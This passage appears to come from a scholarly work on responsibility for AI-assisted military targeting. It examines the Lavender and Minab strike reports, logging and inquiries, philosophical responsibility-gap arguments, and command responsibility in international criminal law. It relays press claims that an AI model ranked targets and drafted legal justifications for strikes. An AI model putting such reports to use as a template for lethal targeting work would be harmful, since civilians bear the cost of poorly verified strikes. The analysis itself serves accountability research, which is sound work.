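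The best-known allegations concern Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. According to *+972 Magazine*, whose findings Responsible Statecraft summarises, Lavender produced lists of suspected militants, officers approved names within seconds, and the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. The army disputed this, telling *The Guardian* in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

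Responsible Statecraft calls this the "best forensically documented example" of such targeting, which overstates the evidence. The magazine relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Several gave similar accounts, which deserve to be taken seriously, but testimony is not forensic evidence, and outsiders cannot trace a civilian's death to a specific entry on a Lavender list. The approval log would help a lot. If it showed that an officer approved a name 20 seconds after it appeared, he could not have checked much, even if he remembers checking carefully.

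### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The building had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the American target database still listed it as military.

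American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

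Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and other news organisations. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays Bloomberg's account. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and commercial satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the military's targeting database.

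Some staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

AI's role in these deaths is unproved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg, says the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Both may be right, since Maven could have passed on a false label that people had entered years before. Accounts of Claude's role also differ. The Decoder's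 *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, not AI, because people had supplied the outdated data. The outdated data explains the false label but not why nobody caught it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. To find out whether Maven contributed, an investigator would have to know whether people doing a slower review would have checked a recent image.

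CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement is consistent with all of these accounts, because a human can make the final decision without checking the target. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Investigators therefore need to know which images and warnings the staff could have seen, and how much time they had.

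A large headquarters could verify the targets for 1,000 strikes in a day, although Responsible Statecraft claims that people cannot. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 500 hours, which 63 people could work in one eight-hour shift. This would be especially manageable for buildings that had been in the headquarters' database for years. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, however, had shrunk from ten people to one, according to The Intercept (2026), and one person would need more than two months for the same work. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely worked as programmed while the humans may have been unable to keep up. Staffing partly determined how far behind they fell.

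None of these accounts suggests that Maven's behaviour changed through learning during the campaign. If anything, the fault lay in information that had not been updated for years. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and Zee News reports that they have already found some anomalies. If an investigator tested the current Maven on the Minab data, it might therefore flag the school, but that would not show how the version used in February behaved. A fair test would require a preserved copy of that version and the data it received at the time.

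### An inquiry that nobody can read

According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible. The usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. A US official said that a separate inquiry by an officer from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace it. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, saying that both could have happened at once.

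The outside officer submitted findings in April. CENTCOM kept them and let only a handful of officers see the interviewed service members' accounts, although those accounts might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether Maven was used to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) notes that by September the Pentagon had still not answered publicly and was citing the inquiry as its reason. The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026) cites reports that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest. President Trump had said in July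 that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

Outsiders had no access to the military's records, so the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video footage, human rights reports and interviews. Such work can identify a missile and establish who died, but it cannot show what was on a planner's screen.

Minab at least got an inquiry. In May, Cooper told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept. If those munitions killed any other civilians, the first obstacle to establishing what happened is that nobody with access to the logs is investigating.

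### Traceability and accountability

Filler argues that traceability is not accountability, because a log does not by itself make anyone answer for what happened. The Minab strike supports his argument. Besides the analyst's note from 2019, the targeting platform contained warnings that intelligence was out of date. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". More logging could establish who dismissed which warning and when, but it could not make CENTCOM release that information.

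Defenders of logging can reply that nobody can be held to account without evidence. A decent log could settle some simple questions about Minab. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began the optional vetting of the intelligence behind a target. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), the school was repeatedly "revalidated" as a military target despite the analyst's concerns. Each revalidation should have left a record of who made it and when, though perhaps not why.

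For such records to lead to accountability, Responsible Statecraft proposes mandatory disclosure of algorithms for reviews after strikes, and independent investigators with a binding right of access, as in civil aviation. Armies will object that published findings help the enemy. That is a good reason to use investigators with security clearance and to remove some details from their reports, but it does little to justify letting the command that carried out a strike decide when anyone else may read about it.

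Responsible Statecraft also makes the stronger claim that algorithmic targeting leaves the basis of a decision "by design unknowable" to commanders, lawyers and courts. Filler replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, shaped by fear, faulty memory and lack of time. He argues that an AI system can keep a far more objective record of the information considered and the options rejected. He attributes any gap in accountability to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology.

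Filler is right about much of this. Software can record to the second what it displayed and what the officer clicked, whereas a tired officer may misremember both. The known failures at Minab were in databases, staffing and command, which people can investigate without understanding a model's parameters. A misreading by a learned recogniser would be harder to investigate, because investigators could replay the error and still not fully explain it.

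His reply is less convincing about why the officer approved the target. A log entry showing that someone approved a target at 10:14 is the same whether that person studied the site or trusted the software. Investigators reportedly found that CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. This was an assumption, so the investigators probably learned of it from interviews. Even with perfect logs, machines can obscure blame when staff rely on a check that the supplier says it never promised.

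An army could require officers to write one sentence about why they believe a target is military before they approve it. At a minute each, 1,000 targets would take about 17 hours of staff time. An entry such as "Recent image shows patrol boats at the pier" would give an investigator something to check, and even "listed by the system" would honestly record that the officer relied on the software. The rule would be worthless if officers pasted in a justification drafted by the software, because the file would then record the software's reason instead of the officer's.

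## Does learning leave no one morally responsible?

When records are missing after a strike, someone may deserve blame even though investigators cannot find out who. Some philosophers see a deeper problem with weapons that learn. They think investigators could have every log and saved model and still find no human whom it would be fair to blame.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general. It has four steps:

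1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use develops behaviour that its maker can neither predict nor control.
3. The user cannot predict or control this behaviour either.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what the machine does as a result, and nobody else had enough control to take their place.

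When an ordinary machine causes harm, we can hold either its user or its manufacturer responsible. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explains that an operating manual, even an unwritten one, transfers control from maker to user because the user learns from it what the device will do. A manual cannot transfer control in this way if the machine changes its own behaviour after delivery.

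His example is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the software will eventually reach the best average waiting time. But a system that learns by trial and error must make errors on the way, so its makers have to allow them.

Matthias did not want society to give up such machines, and he thought doing so was unrealistic. He wanted moral practice and the law to find a way to deal with the gap.

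The second step is most convincing for in-field learning, which nobody has confirmed in a weapon in service. In the invented truck case, the recogniser stopped learning before take-off, so the contractor could have tested the version that flew. Matthias would answer that tests show how a neural network behaves on the test pictures, but not what it has stored. That is true, but the contractor still had some knowledge and control, even if both were incomplete.

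The argument also depends on what people must foresee. Anyone who retrains a recogniser on footage with hardly any farm trucks can know that it may mistake one for a launcher, even though the programmer could not have known that this farm truck would score above 0.9. We usually blame people for harm of a foreseeable kind even if the details surprise them. For example, a builder who throws bricks off a roof without looking is still to blame if he hits someone, even if he didn't know who was below.

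Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without a proper warning. But he rejects statistics as an answer, because even if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against an error. He is right, but responsibility probably does not require a guarantee.

### Programmer, commander, machine

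Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines that an aircraft controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error and has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

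Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. An army that ignores this condition treats its enemies "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead never learn who was responsible or why. He then considers three candidates for this responsibility.

If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do once they have left home.

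Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible if they do. But Sparrow argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets differs from an inaccurate gun, because orders influence what it does without determining it. In his view, it therefore becomes unfair at some point to blame the officer.

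The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. It could be responsible only if people could punish it, and for Sparrow punishment requires suffering that others would take seriously. Destroying a drone does not meet this requirement. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so using it in place of a soldier would still send a person into battle.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because using them is unfair either to their potential victims or to the officer who is held responsible for something he could not control.

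This argument is about much more capable weapons than the drone in the truck case. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of his time were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A recogniser that turns a picture into a score has no reasons of its own. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* goes further and denies that machines can decide anything, because they only "execute processes". If so, there is no second decision-maker who could take over the commander's responsibility. But the commander might still have an excuse, because people can lack control over a process just as they can over another person.

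Even if a machine could decide, its choice would not necessarily cancel the commander's responsibility. Suppose an officer assigns a soldier with a record of violence to guard prisoners, and the soldier beats them. The soldier chose to do it, but the officer is also to blame.

Sparrow also accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so one such accident would not rule out a weapon.

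### The decision to launch

In the *reckless* version of the invented truck case, the commander knows that nobody has tested the overnight update and sends the drone into farmland anyway. In the *careful* version, the contractor has tested the update on 3,000 new pictures of different farm trucks without a false alarm. Scouts have seen no civilians in the sector, and the commander limits the flight to ten minutes. Then a farmer drives in from the next village with irrigation pipes on his truck, and the recogniser mistakes them for launch tubes.

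A common reply to both philosophers is that choosing to use an unpredictable weapon can itself be wrong. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend this reply using Sparrow's own comparison between robots and child soldiers. Sparrow thinks both have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them but too little moral understanding to be blamed themselves.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller think it is clear who is responsible when child soldiers kill. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central and eastern Africa and made them fight. Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the resulting deaths. Since Kony wanted atrocities, Simpson and Müller add an everyday example. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets him drive alone is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive.

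They accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible. But no adult had armed the boys and sent them out to kill, as armies do with their weapons.

*Practical Judgment* supports the same reply, with a condition. Using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous. This is clearly true of the reckless commander, who was aware that he did not know how the new version would behave. It may also be true of a manager who refused to give the programmer more time to collect pictures of trucks.

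The reply does not cover the careful commander, who took sensible precautions. If the mere possibility of error made him negligent, every artillery officer would be negligent too. If no test of a learning weapon were ever good enough, the careful commander would be to blame after all. That would be a reason not to use the weapon, but it would also mean that there is no responsibility gap.

### Known risks and bad luck

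Simpson and Müller have a different reply for the careful commander, which starts with the example of a bridge. Engineers build the bridge to a required standard, and a sign limits vehicles to five tons. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too.

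Suppose a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge. Nobody is to blame, because building the bridge to survive such a flood would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". Setting it is partly a moral decision, since someone must weigh the resources a safer design would need against the harm that failures would cause.

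A single failure may not show whether a product meets the standard. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is within that limit. The company is still responsible for them, because it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm, but it is not necessarily blameworthy. Simpson and Müller expect autonomous weapons to create the same "blameworthiness" gap.

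Suppose the army in the careful version allows one false alarm per 1,000 trucks, and the recogniser meets this standard exactly. If the drones examine 5,000 trucks during the war, the army should expect about five false alarms. Nobody can predict which trucks will cause them, but the army can be responsible for accepting the rate. This is the best answer to Matthias's objection to statistics.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient takes the drug for his own benefit and may refuse it, while nobody asked the farmer whether he accepted the drone. Simpson and Müller therefore make the fair distribution of risk the central moral question.

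In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson restates their conditions. The risk to non-combatants must be lower than it would be if the army fought without these weapons, and as low as technology allows. Suppose that soldiers hunting the launchers would kill four civilians a month on average and the drones three. The drones meet the first condition, but if another night of testing would reduce the three deaths to two, the army fails the second. An army that retrains its drones every night would have to keep checking that it meets both.

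This reply handles the case of the careful commander, but it accepts part of Matthias's conclusion, since no one would be to blame for some deaths. Floods and ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which no one is to blame, so learning did not create the problem, but it can make such deaths more frequent. Whether Sparrow's condition is met depends on whether an army that openly accepted the risk counts as someone responsible. The farmer's family would learn who had accepted the risk and why, although they might reasonably want more.

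### Several people, or an institution

A search for one responsible person can fail because several people are responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command solves this problem. In the reckless version, a manager may have refused to allow time for better footage, a staff officer may have allowed untested updates, and the commander chose farmland. Each could have known that their own decision was careless.

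Dividing responsibility this way does not help in the version of the case where everyone was careful, because there is no fault to divide among people who did nothing wrong. Several minor faults can also lead to four deaths, and blaming each person a little may seem far too weak a response.

Sometimes the fault lies in how people work together. Suppose the contractor assumes the army tests every update, while the army assumes the contractor does. Each person may have had good reason to rely on the others, but the army should have had a rule about who does the testing. An institution can make such rules, keep records and change its conduct even after the original staff have left.

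Simpson claims that an individual or a corporate body is always responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, even if nobody deserves blame. He extends this to decision-support systems. If a system recommends a surprising plan and a commander follows it in line with official guidance, those who authorised and regulate the system are mainly responsible. The commander deserves neither blame if the plan fails nor praise if it succeeds.

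This excuses commanders too easily. A commander may have information that the system lacks, for instance that the harvest began that morning and the roads are full of trucks. Official approval of the software does not justify ignoring that information.

Sparrow's view of punishment also makes it hard to hold an army responsible. An army cannot suffer any more than a drone can, so if only things that suffer can be responsible, neither can be. Supporters of institutional responsibility therefore need a different test. They could say that an institution consists of people who can understand criticism and change what it does, whereas a recogniser only receives new parameters.

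Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree in advance to be responsible for whatever a weapon does. That person would hold a prestigious office and give up some freedom in return. This proposal covers the careful version because it doesn't depend on fault. But agreeing to answer for the deaths does not make that person guilty of them, just as a father who promises to pay for every window his children break has not broken any himself. An officer whose promotion depends on accepting the office may also have little choice.

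### The "Accountability Horizon"

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that no satisfactory division of responsibility among individuals exists once AI agents become autonomous enough. Their mathematical model contains humans and AI agents that influence one another. For each type of outcome, a satisfactory division must meet four conditions, or axioms:

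- *Attributability*: an agent has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- *Foreseeability Bound*: an agent's share is no larger than the probability it could have given the outcome, based on its own action and knowledge.
- *Non-Vacuity*: at least one agent has more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: all the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which humans and AI agents affect one another in turn. For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1: how far it acts outside human approval and how far it forms beliefs independently of its human supervisor. Call the lowest result in the loop *a*. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. In a loop with *n* members, therefore,

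largest possible total of the shares = n × (1 − a)

If this total is below 1, the shares cannot meet the fourth condition. That happens when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/n, the threshold called the Accountability Horizon.

In a loop of a commander, a programmer and a drone, if the drone's two numbers are 0.9 and 0.8, *a* is 0.72, which is above the threshold of about 0.67. The shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, so at least 16% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that more audits would help only if they reduced the drone's autonomy.

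The final calculation is correct, but the conditions conflict even without AI. Suppose a gunner acting alone fires a shell that he knows has a 10% chance of hitting a school, and it does. Under the second condition, his share of the responsibility cannot exceed 10%, which leaves 90% that belongs to no one. Yet most people would hold him fully responsible if he took such a risk without a very good reason. The probability of harm helps us decide whether a risk was justified, but it does not limit the blame.

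The example also contradicts their claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the probabilities foreseen by everyone involved add up to at least 1, but in the gunner's case they add up to only 0.1.

The limit on foresight is doubtful too. A commander may have no idea how a fully autonomous drone selects targets but know from experience that it hits the wrong vehicle on 40% of its flights. The limit would still put his foresight at zero. A formula in the paper's appendix includes how common an outcome is in general, but the limit used in the proof leaves this out.

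Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the missing share with the theorem's own formula, whose result becomes positive exactly at the threshold. They acknowledge that these tests check the model's internal consistency and are not evidence about real systems.

A military chain of command fits the model poorly. In the truck case, orders went from the humans to the drone during the flight, and after the link failed nobody could respond to what it did. There was no feedback loop, so the theorem does not apply. A loop appears only over several days, when footage from the drones goes back to the programmer and retraining changes the drones. Even then, the model requires the feedback to settle into a single stable state, which nobody can guarantee in a war against an enemy who also adapts.

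The proof also requires that nobody outside the loop be able to affect the outcome. But a chain of command exists partly so that superiors can intervene. A general who could have grounded the drones affected what happened to the farmer, so he can bear some responsibility.

Armies also don't have to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. A commander and an operator can both be fully to blame for the same death. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite a legal rule that makes each wrongdoer liable for all of an indivisible harm. Their model also allows AI agents to have shares, so a division could meet all four conditions and still assign much of the responsibility to the drone.

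They note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The theorem is therefore best understood as a warning against dividing responsibility among individuals by what each foresaw. It does not prove that learning weapons leave nobody responsible.

### Blame, explanation and repair

According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame. In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their conduct to those it affects. In a *public accountability gap*, officials cannot explain their conduct to a body entitled to judge it. In an *active responsibility gap*, people do not recognise or fulfil their duties to prevent future harm.

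Only the first of these necessarily arises in the careful version. The commander can still tell the farmer's family and a board of inquiry why he launched the drone, even if nobody can fully explain the recogniser's error. He and the contractor now also have a duty to ground the drones, collect pictures of trucks carrying pipes and retest the recogniser. If they do nothing and a drone hits another truck carrying pipes, they can no longer call it bad luck. A state can owe compensation even if nobody is to blame.

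People may still want someone to suffer for the deaths. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher introduced the term *retribution gap* for cases in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody is a suitable target. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists him with Matthias and Sparrow among the writers who discuss this objection to military robots. The danger is that people will punish someone who does not deserve it.

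An experiment on drone strikes suggests that people judge humans and machines differently. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz asked survey participants about a decision whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound, endangering a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI agent or an autonomous drone.

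About 72% of participants were comfortable judging the AI agent morally, but only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Among those who were comfortable, more than 80% thought the decision-maker should launch, whether it was human or not. But their blame for launching or cancelling followed a different pattern for humans than for machines. The researchers explain this by saying that people see a pilot as part of a military organisation that can justify his actions, and are less inclined to see a machine that way.

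The participants judged a deliberate choice rather than a recognition error, and the machines did not change through learning, so the results don't show whom people would blame in the truck case. They suggest that a chain of command affects how people judge the person at the controls. It may protect a pilot who acts with approval from blame, but not necessarily an operator whose machine does something nobody ordered.

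### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such an operator a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, even if they had little control, protecting the system and the organisations behind it.

Simpson gives an example that fits this idea, although he does not use Elish's term. He imagines a ship's defence system that must shoot down 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. It fires only while an operator holds down a button, so she formally approves every shot. But she has

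5 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 seconds

per target, while people need about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. Simpson calls such an arrangement exploitative, because the military could hold her liable for mistakes and avoid responsibility itself.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had more time than this, but still very little. After the official finding that the crew had followed procedures, attention turned to the procedures and the system. In the truck case, the operator would be easier to blame, because the log records that she launched the drone, while the decisions to retrain the recogniser in one night and skip the tests may appear only in a contractor's messages.

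The same strike can create both a responsibility gap, in which too little blame is assigned, and a moral crumple zone, in which one person takes too much of it. The people who approved untested updates may escape attention while the operator loses her career. An army can make this less likely by recording before each mission which decisions the operator can really make and how long she has to make them. An officer who gives her more targets than she can check should answer for the ones she can't.

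## Can a commander be punished for what a learning weapon does?

A commander can deserve blame for a strike without having committed a crime. The most relevant offences are war crimes, serious violations of IHL for which individuals can go to prison. National courts can try these crimes, and so can the International Criminal Court (ICC), under a 1998 treaty called the Rome Statute.

Prosecutors could try to convict the commander in the invented truck case in two ways. They could charge him as a perpetrator, arguing that he attacked civilians himself when he sent the drone. That charge would depend on his own act and state of mind. They could instead rely on *command responsibility*, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but only if somebody else committed a crime.

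Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that machines cannot bear criminal responsibility under current national or international law. They treat the legal routes for assigning responsibility as open to dispute when a weapon behaves unpredictably.

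### What the commander must have had in mind

Most crimes require a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. In the truck case, the main possibilities would be:

- *Direct intent*: the commander wants the drone to kill villagers.
- *Indirect intent*: he wants to destroy launchers, but is practically certain that the drone will kill villagers as well.
- *Recklessness*: he knows that the drone may kill villagers and takes this risk without sufficient justification.
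- *Negligence*: he overlooks a risk that a careful officer would have noticed.

Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. It is close to recklessness, and lawyers have long argued about how the two differ.

Either direct or indirect intent is enough for a war crime under both main treaties. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge", and a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Because the article uses "will" rather than "may", many scholars conclude that it excludes recklessness. Saxon (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, reads the ICC's case law the same way. But for the crime of attacking civilians, Article 8 separately requires that the attack be directed "intentionally",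 and Bo and colleagues report that lawyers still disagree about whether this word covers *dolus eventualis*.

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" attacking civilians is a war crime if the attack causes death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, "wilfully" covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and that in cases of doubt prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the individual attacked was a combatant. They sentenced Galić to 20 years in prison, and the appeal judges raised the sentence to life.

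The judges also found that the campaign against Sarajevo's civilians was deliberate, so Galić's conviction did not depend on recklessness. Later judgments of the same tribunal repeated the definition, but the ICC does not have to follow it. The same launch could therefore be a war crime under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute. States can choose either standard for their own courts, so much depends on national law.

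The test for cases of doubt is also hard to apply to the truck case, because it assumes that somebody looked at the target, and nobody looked at the farm truck. A court would instead have to ask whether a reasonable commander could have believed that this version of the recogniser would distinguish farm trucks from launchers.

Carelessness before an attack is usually not enough for a conviction. IHL requires attackers to take precautions, such as verifying targets, but Bo and colleagues point out that no war crime consists only of failing to take them. Such a failure can still help prove intent. Saxon notes that the appeal judges in the Galić case similarly accepted that an indiscriminate attack can be circumstantial evidence that the attackers were aiming at civilians.

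This kind of inference works best with accurate weapons. In his analysis of Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power network in 2022 and 2023, Saxon argues that the Shahed drone's reputation for precision makes months of excessive damage look intentional. An unpredictable recogniser makes intent harder to infer because a mistake is more believable. A commander who wanted to hit farm trucks could blame the recogniser.

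### Between the decision and the strike

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the delay between authorising a cyber weapon and its attack allows a commander to deny knowing what the system would do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar argument about jammed drones. Because international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, he doubts that anyone would prosecute a commander whose drone killed unforeseeably while nobody could observe it.

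According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary, the American law professor Michael Schmitt holds that the people who deploy such a system remain responsible for its effects and for taking precautions before the attack. A delay between the act and the harm is not in itself an excuse. Someone who hides a bomb with a 12-hour timer in a market intends the deaths, even if he is asleep when it explodes and never learns who the victims were. A court would consider what he knew when he set the timer.

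Delay matters more when the commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose he orders drones to hunt launchers in a sector for ten days, and the contractor retrains the recogniser every night. By the last day, the drones are running a version that did not exist when he gave the order. He could not have known its particular faults. But he knew he was authorising attacks by versions he had not seen, and he could have required a test before each flight. Prosecutors would do better to focus on his decision to authorise those attacks without requiring tests than on what he knew about one truck.

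In-field learning would make this harder, because no one could test the new parameters before they affected an attack. Bo and colleagues report that at a 2022 workshop, representatives of some states said their countries would never deploy weapons that learn this way.

The delay also raises the question of whether someone can be guilty for failing to stop an attack. Suppose the radio link had held and the operator had recognised the farm truck on her screen but let the drone continue. Morally, letting it continue is close to attacking the truck herself. According to Bo and colleagues, it is unsettled whether such an omission counts as committing the war crime, and the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

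### Why a drone is not a subordinate

Command responsibility seems to avoid the problem of intent, because a superior can be guilty without having wanted the crime. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to make sure their troops know their obligations, prevent them from breaking the rules, and punish them where necessary. *Duty of commanders* adds that these duties bind the leaders of armed groups as well as state officers. Article 86 covers superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

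For military commanders, Article 28 of the Rome Statute, whose text Public.Law's *Rome Statute* reproduces, has five main elements:

1. The accused is a military commander or effectively acts as one.
2. Forces under his effective command and control commit a crime that the ICC can try.
3. He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit it.
4. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime or to report it to the authorities.
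5. The crime results from his failure to control his forces properly.

The idea of control applies quite well to a drone, since a commander can ground it more easily than he can change a soldier's mind. Bo and colleagues cite the view that a commander keeps effective control if he can monitor the weapon constantly, correct its instructions and abort its mission. In the truck case, the commander lost control even by this standard, because jamming cut off all contact with the drone.

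The second element is a greater obstacle. Some writers compare a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon to his relationship with a soldier. Others, including the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, reply that command responsibility requires a chargeable offence, which a machine cannot commit because it has no guilty mind. Human Rights Watch took the same position in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* and added that a commander could not punish a robot afterwards.

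Crootof and Human Rights Watch are right that there is no crime for the commander to have prevented, because a recogniser that gives irrigation pipes a score of 0.93 intends nothing. Calling the drone a subordinate would not help the farmer's family, because a court would then have to examine the drone's state of mind, find none, and acquit the commander.

In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Schmitt argued that anyone who programs such a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing. (The next chapter covers the liability of programmers and their companies.) This is correct, but it covers only cases in which a human has committed a crime, and in the truck case nobody wanted the drone to attack civilians.

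The doctrine applies as usual when a subordinate uses the software as a tool. In a hypothetical variation, an operator who hates the local villagers secretly lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 so that the drones will attack their trucks. She is the perpetrator, and her commander may be responsible for failing to stop her.

A commander would probably face a national court first, and its rules may differ from the ICC's. The Case Matrix Network found at least 16 ICC member states that had adopted all or many of the requirements for military commanders in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, and at least 50 others with some provision for punishing commanders or other superiors.

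### What the commander should have known

How much the commander in this variation must have known depends on the court. The leading case is that of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat colonel whose troops attacked Muslim villages in central Bosnia in 1993. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, a superior was liable if he "had reason to know" of a crime. Blaškić's trial judges took this to mean "should have known". In 2004 the appeal judges rejected that reading and ruled out negligence as a basis for liability. They held that a superior is responsible only if information available to him would have put him on notice. They overturned most of his convictions, partly because of new evidence, and reduced his sentence from 45 years to nine.

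Article 28 is stricter on military commanders because it includes the words "should have known", which the Blaškić judges had refused to read into their own statute. Saxon takes the phrase to cover a commander whose failure to find out was merely negligent.

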